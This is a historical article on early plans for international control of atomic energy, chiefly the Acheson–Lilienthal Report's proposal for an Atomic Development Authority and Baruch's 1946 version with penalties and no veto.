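# International ownership of dangerous capabilities: the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, the Baruch Plan and later schemes for joint control

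## The atomic bomb and the call for international control, 1944 to January 1946

International ownership of a dangerous capability means that several states, or an organisation acting for them, jointly hold a weapon, a plant or a material that any one of them could otherwise use against the others. The most ambitious plan of this kind came in 1946, when the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own and run every part of atomic energy that could lead to a bomb. Negotiations in the United Nations failed, and the Authority never came into being. Governments and scholars have since proposed similar schemes for a NATO missile fleet, plants that make nuclear fuel, missile defence and advanced artificial intelligence.

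All such schemes are vulnerable to seizure, because jointly owned property has to be kept somewhere, and the state that controls that territory can send soldiers to take it.

### Title, custody and release

Ownership combines several powers that a joint scheme can separate. With a safe-deposit box, for example, the customer has title to the jewellery inside, and the bank has custody because it keeps the box in its vault. The box opens only when the customer and a clerk turn two different keys, so neither has the power of release alone. The bank could still drill out the lock, but the prospect of police and courts restrains it. Without them, the bank's custody would matter much more than the customer's title.

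At Quebec in August 1943, before the atomic bomb existed, Prime Minister Winston Churchill and President Franklin Roosevelt agreed that neither Britain nor the United States would use it against a third party without the other's consent, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*. They also agreed to divide the available uranium, part of which had originally belonged to neither country, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books. The United States had custody of the bomb because the factories were on its soil. Britain had only a promise that it would be consulted, since no device in the weapon would have prevented an American crew from dropping it without British consent.

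### Uranium, plutonium and the shared supply chain

Atomic energy comes from changes in the nuclei at the centre of atoms, whereas burning coal rearranges only the electrons at their edge. The heaviest nuclei release energy when they split, a process called fission. A free particle called a neutron can trigger fission, and each fission releases more neutrons, which can split more nuclei. Reactor operators hold this chain reaction steady, but in a bomb it grows until the energy released blows the material apart.

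*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, explained that physicists knew of perhaps a dozen kinds of nucleus that could undergo fission, but that uranium was the only natural substance able to sustain a chain reaction. Thorium, a slightly more abundant metal, cannot do so by itself, but engineers can use it to make an atomic explosive if they have a fairly large amount of uranium to start the process. The consultants therefore wanted controls on both metals. They thought that fusion, the joining of light nuclei that powers the sun, would stay out of reach on earth for the foreseeable future. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, but a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to ignite it, so the dependence on uranium remained.

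Uranium from the ground is not yet a bomb material. More than 99 per cent of it is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction, and only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which can. There are two ways forward:

- **Enrichment** raises the share of uranium-235. The two forms are chemically almost identical, so a plant has to exploit the tiny difference in their weight. The American plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were enormous and consumed huge amounts of electricity.
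- **Plutonium production** uses a reactor, which engineers in the 1940s called a pile. Some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, an element almost absent from nature. Because plutonium is chemically different from uranium, a chemical plant can then separate it.

Both routes end in fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb or a reactor. General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. In April 1945 he estimated that each weapon would have the effect of 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT, and perhaps eventually 100,000 (*Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, Groves 1945).

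A country that wants only electricity mines uranium, refines the ore, and builds either an enrichment plant to make fuel or a reactor that produces plutonium as it runs. A country that wants bombs takes the same steps until near the end, when technicians make the product into a weapon instead of fuel. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report described peaceful and military development as "interchangeable and interdependent" in much of their course. Under a treaty that banned only bombs, any country with a nuclear industry would be close to having a weapon, and its neighbours would have only its good faith as assurance.

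Rich deposits of uranium and thorium occur only under special geological conditions, so an international body would have only a limited number of areas to survey. The consultants rebutted a prediction, attributed to a high official, that common materials such as clay would soon yield atomic energy. If the prediction had been right, controlling the raw material would have been close to hopeless.

### Bohr, Bush and Conant

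For most of the war, American leaders gave little thought to atomic policy after it ended. The first sustained argument for international control came from Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist who escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and joined the Anglo-American project. Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that he urged both men to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and to open negotiations on controlling it.

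In a memorandum of July 1944, which Bohr (1950) later made public in *Bohr Letter to UN*, he argued that any temporary advantage might be outweighed by "a perpetual menace to human security". He expected production to become simpler, until any nation with great industrial resources could make such weapons, so the lead would shrink whatever Washington did. He thought early consultation among the wartime allies might build a confidence that would be much harder to create afterwards. The July memorandum gave few details of how control would work. Bohr added some in March 1945, proposing universal access to scientific information, international control over every major technical enterprise, military as well as industrial, and a standing committee of experts to adjust the rules as the technology changed.

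Bohr had some reason to expect a hearing. He wrote to Churchill that, according to Roosevelt's friend Felix Frankfurter, the president saw grave dangers but also unique opportunities in the project. Roosevelt and Churchill gave their answer in September 1944, when they met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State. In *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* (1944), they rejected the suggestion of telling the world about the bomb with a view to an international agreement. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr to make sure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Roosevelt showed the paper to none of his advisers. After his death, Secretary of War Henry Stimson had to ask London for a photographic copy, which came with a covering note from Churchill, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

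Two of those advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, had meanwhile reached conclusions close to Bohr's. Bush suspected that Roosevelt meant to keep the bomb as an Anglo-American monopoly and use it to police the peace. According to the Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, the two men told Stimson in a memorandum of 30 September 1944 that the lead would last no more than three or four years. They proposed a free exchange of scientific information under an international organisation, whose staff would have unimpeded access to atomic laboratories, industrial plants and military facilities everywhere. Details of manufacture and of the weapon would stay secret. Neither Bush nor Stimson ever sent the proposal to Roosevelt. The blog post *Biological Warfare* (2012) recounts that the two scientists also worked openly on rules for biological warfare, hoping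 to test ideas they could later apply to the bomb.

Neither Bohr nor Bush and Conant proposed international ownership at this point. Under the Bush–Conant scheme, each country would have kept ownership and custody of its plants, but outsiders would have had the right to inspect them.

Others in Washington doubted that there was any hurry. Groves told colleagues in 1945 that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, wanted to press ahead with production and use the monopoly to make Moscow more manageable. The case for an early offer depended on how soon the Soviet Union could build a bomb, which nobody could know in 1945. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, nearly five years after the Bush–Conant memorandum and four years after Groves made his forecast. Bush and Conant had been slightly too pessimistic, and Groves's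 estimate was about five times too long.

### The Agreed Declaration

President Harry Truman, who succeeded Roosevelt in April 1945, told the Soviet leader Josef Stalin in July only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin already knew about the bomb from his spies. The bombing of Hiroshima then made the weapon public. Stimson had wondered whether it was safe to share anything with a police state, but his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* of 11 September (Stimson 1945) concluded that the United States could not use the bomb as a lever to change Soviet society. It recommended consulting Britain and then proposing to Moscow an agreement to limit the bomb as an instrument of war and encourage peaceful uses of atomic energy. Stimson's deputy, Patterson, endorsed the plan in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson)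 to President Truman*.

On 15 November 1945 Truman read out a joint statement with the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, which became known as the Agreed Declaration. It opens with three reasons for control: the new weapons were more destructive than anything before them, there could be no adequate military defence against them, and no single nation could keep a monopoly of them (Truman Library, 1945).

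The third reason was the one Americans disputed. Sceptics pointed to how much technical experience lay behind the bomb and doubted that other countries had the industry to repeat the work. Barnard and colleagues thought the opposing case stronger, because competent scientists everywhere knew the basic physics, countries were building the required industry to raise living standards, and the incentive to catch up was overwhelming.

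The three leaders conceded that no system of safeguards could guarantee against "a nation bent on aggression". They offered to exchange basic science at once with any country that would reciprocate. They would share industrial know-how only after the world had devised enforceable safeguards, because military production depended largely on the same methods. They called for a United Nations commission to work out these safeguards in stages, completing each one to build confidence for the next.

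The Soviet Union had not taken part in drafting any of this, so Byrnes arranged for the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers to meet in Moscow in December. Zaidi and Dafoe write that he had by then moved towards cooperation, after finding that the bomb did not help him bargain with the Soviets. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* says the Soviets put atomic energy last on a long agenda and accepted the commission on one condition, that it report to the UN Security Council. The ministers agreed on 26 December to sponsor the necessary resolution, according to the US government chronology *Disarmament Negotiations*.

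### The Security Council and its veto

That stipulation mattered because of how the Council votes. In 1946 it had eleven members, five of them permanent: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Under the UN Charter's voting rules, reproduced in the United Nations' *Article 27*, any seven votes decided a procedural question, such as the Council's own rules. Every other decision needed seven votes including those of all five permanent members. Any permanent member could therefore veto such a decision, even if the other ten members supported it. The Council now has fifteen members and needs nine votes, the United Nations' *Voting System* explains, but the veto remains. A permanent member can abstain without blocking a decision.

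Under the UN Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Security Council votes on peaceful settlement. This rule does not cover votes on sanctions or military force, so a permanent member that broke a treaty on atomic weapons could veto any enforcement against itself.

The great powers defended the veto at the San Francisco conference in 1945, where governments completed the Charter. They argued that they could not be expected to take on a duty to act in so serious a matter because of a decision they had opposed. They added that the Council of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had required unanimity among all its members, so the new rule would be less obstructive. They also extended the veto to the preliminary question of whether a matter was procedural.

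*United Nations Atomic Energy Commission stalls out*, a history from the Y-12 weapons plant at Oak Ridge, overstates the case when it treats the Soviet condition as a device to assure Soviet control. Any permanent member, including the United States, could block the Council, and the American delegate told the General Assembly's committee that the security side of the problem justified the Council's role.

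### The position in January 1946

On 24 January 1946 the General Assembly, in its first resolution, created the UN Atomic Energy Commission. The count in the UN General Assembly's *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems* (1946) is 47 in favour and none against, with four members not voting. The Assembly took the Commission's four tasks almost word for word from the Agreed Declaration. The Commission was to make specific proposals:

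1. for exchanging basic scientific information among all nations for peaceful ends;
2. for controlling atomic energy to the extent necessary to ensure its peaceful use;
3. for eliminating atomic weapons, and other major weapons of mass destruction, from national armaments;
4. for effective safeguards, by inspection and other means, to protect states that complied against those that did not.

The work was to proceed in stages, but the Assembly did not settle whether control had to come before or after the elimination of weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union soon took opposite positions on this.

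The Commission consisted of one representative from each member of the Security Council, plus Canada whenever it had no seat there. It could only make recommendations. The Council could issue directions to it on security matters and withhold its reports from publication. According to the United Nations' record of the meeting, *Dix-septième séance plénière* (1946), several delegations complained that the membership was unrepresentative, but none of them voted against it. The American delegate assured them that inaction by the Council could not block the Commission's work, but he was referring to its studies, not to carrying out a plan.

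The United States still had a monopoly on atomic bombs, but it had few of them. Zaidi and Dafoe put the stockpile at fewer than twenty even in 1947. In the Soviet Union, the physicist Igor Kurchatov already led a research effort that drew on espionage, as *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during world War II* describes. The government turned the effort into a crash programme after Hiroshima in August 1945. Both countries continued their work during the diplomatic talks.

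The United States did not yet have a plan to put before the Commission. On 7 January Byrnes had appointed a committee to study safeguards. Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson chaired it, and its members included Bush, Conant and Groves. At their first meeting, a week later, they concluded that they could not judge safeguards without a plan, and that the Commission would expect the Americans to supply one.

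## The Acheson–Lilienthal Report: an international owner for dangerous activities

Acheson's committee, which also included John McCloy, a former assistant secretary of war, wanted the plan drawn up by people who could work on it most of the time. On 23 January 1946 it appointed a five-man Board of Consultants. The chairman was David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity. Three members came from industry: Chester Barnard was president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, Charles Thomas was a vice-president of the chemical firm Monsanto, and Harry Winne was in charge of engineering policy at General Electric. The fifth was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, where the Manhattan Project developed the bomb. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, calls him the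 primary author of the final text.

Barnard and colleagues recalled that they were far apart in their views and rather gloomy at first, and expected only to list several schemes with the strengths and limits of each. They toured Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, questioned scientists, industrial experts and geologists, and after about a month agreed on the essentials of one plan. Acheson's committee saw a draft in early March, argued over it with the consultants, and sent the revised version to Byrnes on 17 March. When the State Department published it on 28 March, Byrnes presented it as material for public discussion rather than American policy. The consultants called it "a place to begin" and left much to whoever would negotiate the Authority's charter.

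### The case against relying on inspection

The obvious plan in early 1946, and the one the consultants started with, was a treaty that banned atomic weapons and relied on international inspectors to enforce the ban. Each country would keep mining uranium and running its own plants for peaceful purposes, while inspectors made sure that no material went into bombs. Civil and military work share most of the same steps, so the inspectors could not simply look for a forbidden type of building. They would have to follow the material through every stage of each path from ore to weapon and verify where it was going, because no single checkpoint would be reliable enough on its own.

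The consultants cited an estimate that one diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by passing it as a gas through porous barriers, would need 300 inspectors. They did not show how the figure was reached. Inspectors would check accounts and instruments, question people of any rank, and keep track of where scientists and engineers, probably including students, were employed. Firms would have to reveal some of their industrial secrets. The consultants thought Americans would find all this as obnoxious as anybody else would. Sooner or later a government would threaten or bribe an inspector, or be accused of it, and the incident would become a diplomatic quarrel.

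The inspectors would also know less than the people they were inspecting. If a country's engineers found a simpler way to enrich uranium and meant to cheat, they would hide the discovery, and inspectors could not search effectively for a factory without knowing how it worked. To keep up, the inspecting agency would need to do advanced research of its own. The consultants doubted that scientists capable of such research would choose a career in auditing and policing. They feared that an agency limited to policing would attract the sort of men who had joined the Prohibition squads.

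Of its objections to a ban enforced by inspection, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report gave most weight to national rivalry. Under such a ban, every industrial country would still compete for uranium, which it could use in peacetime industry and might need in a war. Each government would watch its neighbours' stocks grow, and if it suspected a neighbour of cheating, it would have a reason to start secret work of its own. The scheme would therefore keep producing the fear that the inspectors were supposed to calm.

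These arguments are not equally strong. Governments that badly wanted a treaty could have paid for 300 inspectors per plant and tolerated the annoyance. The argument from rivalry is harder to answer, but it also applies to the consultants' own plan, since a government that fears its neighbour has a motive to mine in secret whoever owns the legal mines. International ownership would mainly stop that government from building most of a weapons programme in the open and describing it as a power industry.

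The consultants considered inspection a vital part of any system, but they wanted to limit it to what a competent staff could manage.

### Making the operation itself illegal

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report's central proposal was to end the legal right of states and their citizens to carry on dangerous activities. Only the Atomic Development Authority would be allowed to mine uranium, enrich it or make plutonium.

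If governments may lawfully mine uranium, an inspector who finds a national mine must still trace the ore through refineries and plants to learn whether any of it ends up in a weapon. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation from the day it opens. Barnard and colleagues described such a mine as a "red light", because nobody would have to wait for evidence about how the government meant to use the ore. Similarly, a government that built a plutonium reactor could not excuse itself by saying that it wanted electricity, because building the reactor was itself a violation.

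Similarly, a fishing warden enforcing a catch limit has to weigh the fish in every boat, but if the law bans boats from the lake, he can do most of his work from the shore.

The rule also gives earlier warning, because mining comes at the start of the process, long before anyone has a bomb. The consultants wanted danger signals early enough for other nations to act, alone or together. They expected a seizure of the Authority's property to be an equally clear signal.

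The plan still depended on someone noticing an illegal mine. The consultants admitted that camouflage or a remote site could make a particular operation much harder to find. But they thought no government could hide the whole undertaking, from mine to bomb, if it was arming on a scale large enough to threaten others. This leaves open how few bombs amount to a threat. The United States had dropped only two on Japan, and a programme of that size would be easier to conceal than the large one the consultants had in mind.

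### What the Authority would own, run and license

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* classed an activity as dangerous if it solved any one of the three main problems of making a bomb, either as it stood or after subtle alterations. Those problems were obtaining the raw material, producing enough fissile material of suitable quality, and turning it into a weapon. Uranium mining therefore counted as dangerous, although a mine's owner would still need plants and weapons workshops to make a bomb.

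The consultants could have given the Authority control of everything atomic. They thought such a monopoly would be hard to live under, and would revive some of the irritation and deceit that they expected from inspection. They proposed this division instead:

| Activity | Who could carry it out | The Authority's part |
|---|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | The Authority only | Owns or leases deposits, runs mines and refineries, keeps the stocks |
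| Enriching uranium; making and separating plutonium | The Authority only | Owns and runs the plants |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority only | Runs the laboratories |
| Power reactors using denatured fuel, of about 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts | States and private firms, under licence | Reviews designs, leases fuel, visits often |
| Small reactors for research or for making radioactive materials | States and private bodies, under licence | Leases fuel, sends occasional visitors |
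| Use of radioactive tracers in medicine, science and industry | Anyone | No restriction on safety grounds |

The Authority's geologists would survey the world continuously and keep a permanent right to return to any region if new knowledge justified it. The consultants hoped that this access could narrow as the surveyors ruled areas out. The Authority would also sell by-products such as vanadium and radium through ordinary commercial channels. Former owners would expect compensation, and somebody would have to choose which mines to work when the world did not need them all. The consultants thought both problems could be solved but left the terms to the negotiators.

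The production plants would also make the Authority a large supplier of electricity, because reactors that make plutonium give off a great deal of heat. The consultants estimated that for each kilowatt from a licensed reactor, the plants that had made its fuel would generate about one more. An international monopoly operating inside national economies would therefore own roughly half of all atomic power. To limit friction, the consultants suggested that the Authority hand over the electricity at the power station and let each government decide how to transmit, distribute and use it. Countries might bid against one another for the licensed power stations, with those short of coal, oil and water power offering the most.

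Although the plan was meant to prevent atomic war, it included an international laboratory for atomic explosives. The consultants pointed out that weapon design was in its infancy, and an agency that knew nothing of new designs could not tell which materials and plants had become dangerous. They applied the same argument to enrichment. No law of nature required plants as big as those at Oak Ridge, and the Authority had to be the first to know if someone found a smaller method.

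Fissile material would remain the Authority's property even inside a national reactor. According to the chapter on the Authority's functions in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a government that wanted a research reactor would submit the design, obtain a licence and lease denatured fuel. The lease would give the Authority's staff a right of entry. Power reactors would have no place to insert natural uranium or thorium, from which they could make new fissile material, and might include iron or lead parts that nobody could remove.

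Most visitors to these reactors would be engineers giving technical advice, and the consultants expected them to learn more than a police inspector would. The Authority could also design its own plants with layouts and methods that were easy to audit, and might leave a deposit unmined if it could not keep reliable accounts of the ore. As a power producer, it would hear about large demands for electricity, which might point to a hidden enrichment plant.

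The Authority would still have no mine, plant or lease in some places. If it suspected a laboratory in one of them, it might take its evidence to an international body, possibly the International Court, and try to establish a prima facie case, meaning one strong enough to require an answer. If the judges found the reasons adequate, they could ask the government to let the Authority's staff in. Barnard and colleagues thought this intruded little enough on sovereignty to be practical, though they conceded that it raised many questions. One is what happens if the government refuses. A refusal would be a warning, but a much less certain one than an illegal mine, because the government might be protecting some other secret.

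### Strategic balance

Under the finished scheme in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, no nation would legally own atomic weapons, fissile material, the raw materials for it, or the plants that could produce it. The Authority would legally own the plants and its staff would have everyday custody of them, but a host government could still seize them with its army.

The consultants accepted that the Authority could not stop a state from seizing the plants and stocks on its soil. They wrote in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that a United Nations guard might be desirable but could be "little more than a token". They relied instead on the location of the plants. If one state seized those on its soil, other states could respond by taking over similar ones on theirs. The consultants wanted the charter to fix how the Authority would distribute its property, so that this protection would survive even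 if the Authority or the United Nations collapsed. The countries that received production plants would be chosen on security grounds, and each could then choose a site to suit its own economy.

An example with four countries, A, B, C and D, shows how this would work. Its timings draw on a speech that Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman chose to present the American plan, gave to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946 (reproduced by the Atomic Archive). He estimated that a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might produce a bomb in 12 months. A country starting from nothing might need several years, and the example assumes four. It also assumes that the other governments need one month to agree on what has happened and respond.

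Suppose first that all the plants are in A. A's army seizes them, and A has a bomb 12 months later. B, C and D start from nothing a month after the seizure and have their first bombs in month 49. For about three years, A can threaten them without fear of atomic retaliation. Their best chance is to attack A with conventional forces during the first year.

If each country instead has one plant, A still gets a bomb 12 months after seizing its own. B, C and D take over their plants a month after A and have bombs in month 13. A therefore has a lead of only one month over three other countries. If A's leaders foresee this, they have little reason to seize the plant.

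A could increase its lead by preparing in secret. Baruch warned that with secret preparation and the necessary facilities, the time from seizure to bomb might be much shorter than 12 months. If A has already built its weapons workshops and can finish a bomb four months after the seizure, its lead grows to nine months, even though every country has an identical plant.

| Arrangement | A's first bomb | First bombs in B, C and D | A's lead |
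|---|---|---|---|
| All plants in A | Month 12 | Month 49 | 37 months |
| One plant in each country | Month 12 | Month 13 | 1 month |
| One plant in each, with secret preparation by A | Month 4 | Month 13 | 9 months |

A's lead equals the others' delay in responding plus the difference between their production time and A's. Spreading the plants removes most of that difference when nobody has prepared. It doesn't shorten the delay in responding, and it cannot stop one country from training weapon designers while its neighbours do not. The arithmetic also holds only if B, C and D stay together. If B sides with A, each side has two plants. The consultants wrote of a balance "among nations" without saying which nations should have plants, or how many.

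Strategic balance makes it harder for one state to get ahead, but it also brings every host closer to a weapon. Before the Authority arrived, B, C and D were four years from a bomb. Once it has built its plants on their soil, they are one year away, so a single seizure could produce four atomic powers in little more than a year.

The consultants also wanted to lengthen the interval by having the Authority keep its stocks small, hold them as far as possible in forms unsuitable for bombs, and choose plant designs that were difficult to misuse. They thought that with these precautions a state would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough bombs to significantly affect a war. This is somewhat more hopeful than Baruch's estimate, which covered only the first bomb, although he too doubted that anyone would start a war with just one.

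### The transition from American monopoly

In 1946 the world matched the first row of the table, with the United States as country A. The consultants acknowledged that while the only large plants were American, other nations had to trust that the United States had peaceful purposes or seek safety in secret programmes of their own.

Moving to a balanced arrangement would take years, and the consultants' first draft included little about how to get there. Bush, Conant and Groves pressed them to describe a transition in stages. Bush pointed out that American troops were going home quickly while the Soviet Union kept large armies, so giving up the American monopoly in one step would leave Moscow militarily ahead.

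In the revised version, the Authority would first begin its survey and take control of uranium and thorium, because the rest of the plan depended on this control. It would also set up laboratories, start planning future plants, and perhaps keep interim accounts of production in American plants. It would then take control of industrial plants, and after that of explosives. The charter might require the Authority to certify that it controlled raw materials before it took on certain other functions.

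The United States would release its knowledge in a similar order. Acheson's committee outlined four steps:

1. During the negotiations, it would reveal what other governments needed to judge whether the plan could work.
2. Once governments had established the Authority, it would supply most of the remaining scientific knowledge.
3. When the Authority was ready to run production plants, it would hand over the industrial know-how.
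4. It would explain how to build a bomb only at the last stage, when the Authority was ready to take over research on explosives.

The committee estimated that the first step might save as much as a year for a country with the industry, scientists and raw materials to arm itself within five years. It seriously doubted that any country apart from Britain and Canada could keep to such a timetable. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, well within the five years, without any help from the plan.

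Barnard and colleagues also thought the first disclosures tolerable because everything they needed for the opening talks was already public or had been recommended for release. A committee of seven leading Manhattan Project scientists had sorted the project's secrets into three classes. It recommended releasing the first at once and the second eventually, even without international control, for the sake of America's long-term security. The opening talks would require only about a third of the items in the second class.

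Acheson's committee explained in its covering letter that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when it made the proposal or when the Authority began operating. Production had to end at some stage, but Washington would choose when, in light of the world situation. The consultants did not settle what would become of the existing bombs, but listed them among the things the United States would have to give up or transfer to the Authority, on a schedule still to be negotiated.

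If the plan broke down halfway, the United States would still have plants on its own soil. The consultants offered this as a reassurance to Americans, and it was sound. For the Soviet Union, however, the plan meant having to admit foreign geologists for some years while its main rival kept the plants and perhaps went on building bombs. The order of these steps became a central dispute in the negotiations.

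The consultants maintained that the timing of the stages might determine whether governments accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked. This is true of the finished system but less true of the transition, when other countries would not yet have the protection that strategic balance was supposed to give and would depend on American restraint much as before.

### Denaturing

The plan to license reactors depended on denaturing, which means mixing fissile material with another isotope (a form of the same element with a different weight). This makes the material unsuitable for a bomb but still usable in a reactor. For example, engineers can dilute uranium-235 with uranium-238, which reverses enrichment.

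In March, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* stated that there was no known way to make an effective explosive from denatured material without first removing the denaturant, which would take complex installations and considerable skill. The consultants thought a state that diverted the fuel from one licensed power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of bombs.

Secrecy prevented them from giving the technical details, and the public discussion that followed produced some misunderstanding. Groves therefore called together scientists from the Manhattan Project to explain how much safety denaturing could provide. Twelve of them, including Oppenheimer and Thomas, signed a statement that appeared on 9 April in a press release, now part of the Department of State's *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). They still expected denaturing to be useful, but they set out its limits:

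- For some materials, it would not rule out a bomb and would only make the bomb much less effective.
- A state would probably need between one and three years to build separation plants and process enough material for a significant number of bombs.
- If such plants already existed, that interval would shrink to some months. Without reasonable assurance that there were none, it would be unwise to count on a delay of even a year.

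The last point is hard to reconcile with strategic balance. Removing the denaturant requires a plant of the same general type as those at Oak Ridge, and the Authority would run such plants in several countries. A state that seized an enrichment plant and the denatured fuel in its licensed reactors might have both the material and the means to purify it. The delay would then depend on how quickly its engineers could convert the plant.

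By June, Baruch was telling the UN Atomic Energy Commission that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing. The correction barely affected the case for international ownership of mines and production plants, which had never depended on denaturing, but it weakened the case for leaving power reactors in national hands. If these reactors also had to be classed as dangerous, the Authority would come close to the total monopoly that the consultants had wanted to avoid.

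### The shifting line between safe and dangerous

The consultants wrote that the line between safe and dangerous activities "will not stay fixed", and they thought an agency that could not keep re-examining the technology would be unfit for the job. They were less sure who should have the power to redraw the line. Some changes might need the approval of individual nations and others the approval of a UN body such as the Security Council, while the Authority might decide the rest by itself.

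This uncertainty matters because the alarm works only if everyone agrees on what the rules forbid. Suppose a country has built ten licensed power reactors, and a physicist elsewhere then discovers how to make a bomb from their fuel. The Authority reclassifies the reactors as dangerous and asks the country to hand them over. Until it does, it is running forbidden plants, although it has done nothing new and may only be arguing about compensation. Its neighbours must again guess at its motives, which the plan was meant to make unnecessary.

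Summerscales notes that in 1946 only a few places, among them Shinkolobwe in the Belgian Congo and Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia, were known to yield uranium ore good enough for weapons production. By the 1950s uranium had proved more abundant than people had believed, and he concludes that control of the mines was no longer workable. The consultants had predicted many new discoveries and said the Authority should study ways of recovering uranium from poor sources. But they had also hoped that its surveyors would need access to less territory over time, and new deposits would have tended to increase the territory they needed.

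### The missing sanctions

The consultants expected other nations to take "appropriate action" when they saw a danger signal, but they did not list penalties or explain who would decide on them. They suggested that a UN body, perhaps the Security Council, should oversee the Authority much as congressional committees oversee American agencies. If governments also left enforcement to the Council, any permanent member could veto it.

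Summerscales describes the scheme as regulation based on trust. That fits its provisions for day-to-day cooperation but leaves out strategic balance, which the consultants designed in case trust failed. Strategic balance relied on self-help, so in the four-country example, B, C and D could take over the plants on their own territory without anyone's vote.

Self-help of this kind requires a plant to take over, so a country with none on its soil would have to rely on a friendly neighbour. It also suits only the gravest violations. If a government turned back a survey party, or kept a few tonnes of ore that it should have handed in, its neighbours would hardly start making bombs over it. The consultants offered no agreed response between a protest and atomic rearmament, and Baruch made punishment the centre of his own version of the plan.

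## The Baruch Plan: punishment without a veto

Truman asked Baruch to represent the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 17 March 1946, the day Acheson's committee sent its report to Byrnes. Baruch was 75, had made a fortune in finance, and had advised presidents of both parties.

Truman needed Baruch mainly because of Congress, which was still debating a domestic atomic energy law. Many members wanted tight limits on the release of information. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the House of Representatives, concludes that the administration expected to gain more freedom to negotiate by appointing a man whom the public trusted with American security. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm him without a hearing. In return, Baruch assured the committee in writing that there would be no treaty or disclosures without safeguards, and no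 agreement without the consent of Congress. He therefore entered the talks with limits on what he could offer Moscow.

### From March to June

Baruch resented the publication of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which he feared would reduce him to a "messenger boy" for other people's policy. His team included two bankers, John Hancock and Ferdinand Eberstadt, and a mining engineer, Fred Searls. He wanted to keep Acheson's committee and the consultants as advisers, but they declined, partly so that they could oppose him openly if they disagreed. Hancock also had little enthusiasm for the arrangement, because he thought that scientists carried the inflexibility of their field into politics.

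Baruch first hoped to widen the talks to all weapons. Byrnes told him this would be a serious mistake, and a senator advised him to "stick to his knitting". Baruch then pressed for penalties against any state that broke an atomic treaty. Wu suggests that Baruch, having failed to get general disarmament, wanted the atomic treaty to be as secure as possible.

Acheson, Lilienthal and their colleagues on the March report unanimously opposed penalties when they met Baruch's team, apparently because they thought penalties unworkable in the politics of the time. Baruch's side replied that without penalties the plan was only a warning device. Lilienthal agreed but argued that nobody could have absolute security. Baruch later consulted the military chiefs, who were divided. General Dwight Eisenhower and Admiral Chester Nimitz doubted that penalties would be effective or acceptable, while General Carl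 Spaatz favoured them.

Truman approved both the penalties and the removal of the veto over them. At a news conference on 20 June, a reporter asked Truman whether he had directed Baruch to use the Acheson report. Truman answered that Baruch had stated American policy at the president's direction, according to the American Presidency Project.

Historians give different reasons for the consultants' silence on penalties. The Department of Energy says they wanted to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. According to Wu, Conant had told them that sanctions were a matter for the Security Council, and one consultant thought it presumptuous for technical advisers to comment. The two explanations are compatible, but the second implies that the consultants left penalties for politicians to address, as Baruch then did.

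### The two American texts compared

The Department of Energy calls enforcement Baruch's one major change. Much of his speech of 14 June follows the report closely, including the Authority's monopoly on research into explosives and its power to redraw the line between safe and dangerous work, but his language on ownership was looser than the report's.

| Subject | Acheson–Lilienthal Report, March 1946 | Baruch's speech, June 1946 |
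|---|---|---|
| Uranium and thorium deposits | The Authority owns or leases them and does all the mining | The Authority brings supplies under its "dominion"; the form of control varies with the deposit |
| Plants making fissile material | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority has "managerial control or ownership" |
| Fissile material | The Authority owns it | The Authority owns it |
| Location of plants and stocks | Spread to maintain a strategic balance | Spread throughout the world |
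| End of American bomb production | At a stage still to be chosen | After controls are working and punishments are in place |
| Penalties | None specified | Required for five offences |
| Veto | No proposal | No veto to protect violators |

Baruch did not define "dominion". He said the pattern of control would depend on geology, mining, refining and economics, and he wanted as little interference as possible with existing private, corporate and state relationships. A Belgian company might therefore have kept its mine in the Congo and worked it under the Authority's supervision. This would have made the plan easier for mine owners to accept and reduced the compensation the Authority had to pay.

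Letting companies mine under supervision would also have made an illegal mine a less clear warning sign. Inspectors would again have had to find out where the companies' ore went. Baruch repeated the Acheson–Lilienthal Report's claim that visible operation by anyone other than the international authority would be an unambiguous danger signal. That claim holds only for activities reserved for the authority, and his wording left it unclear whether mining was one of them.

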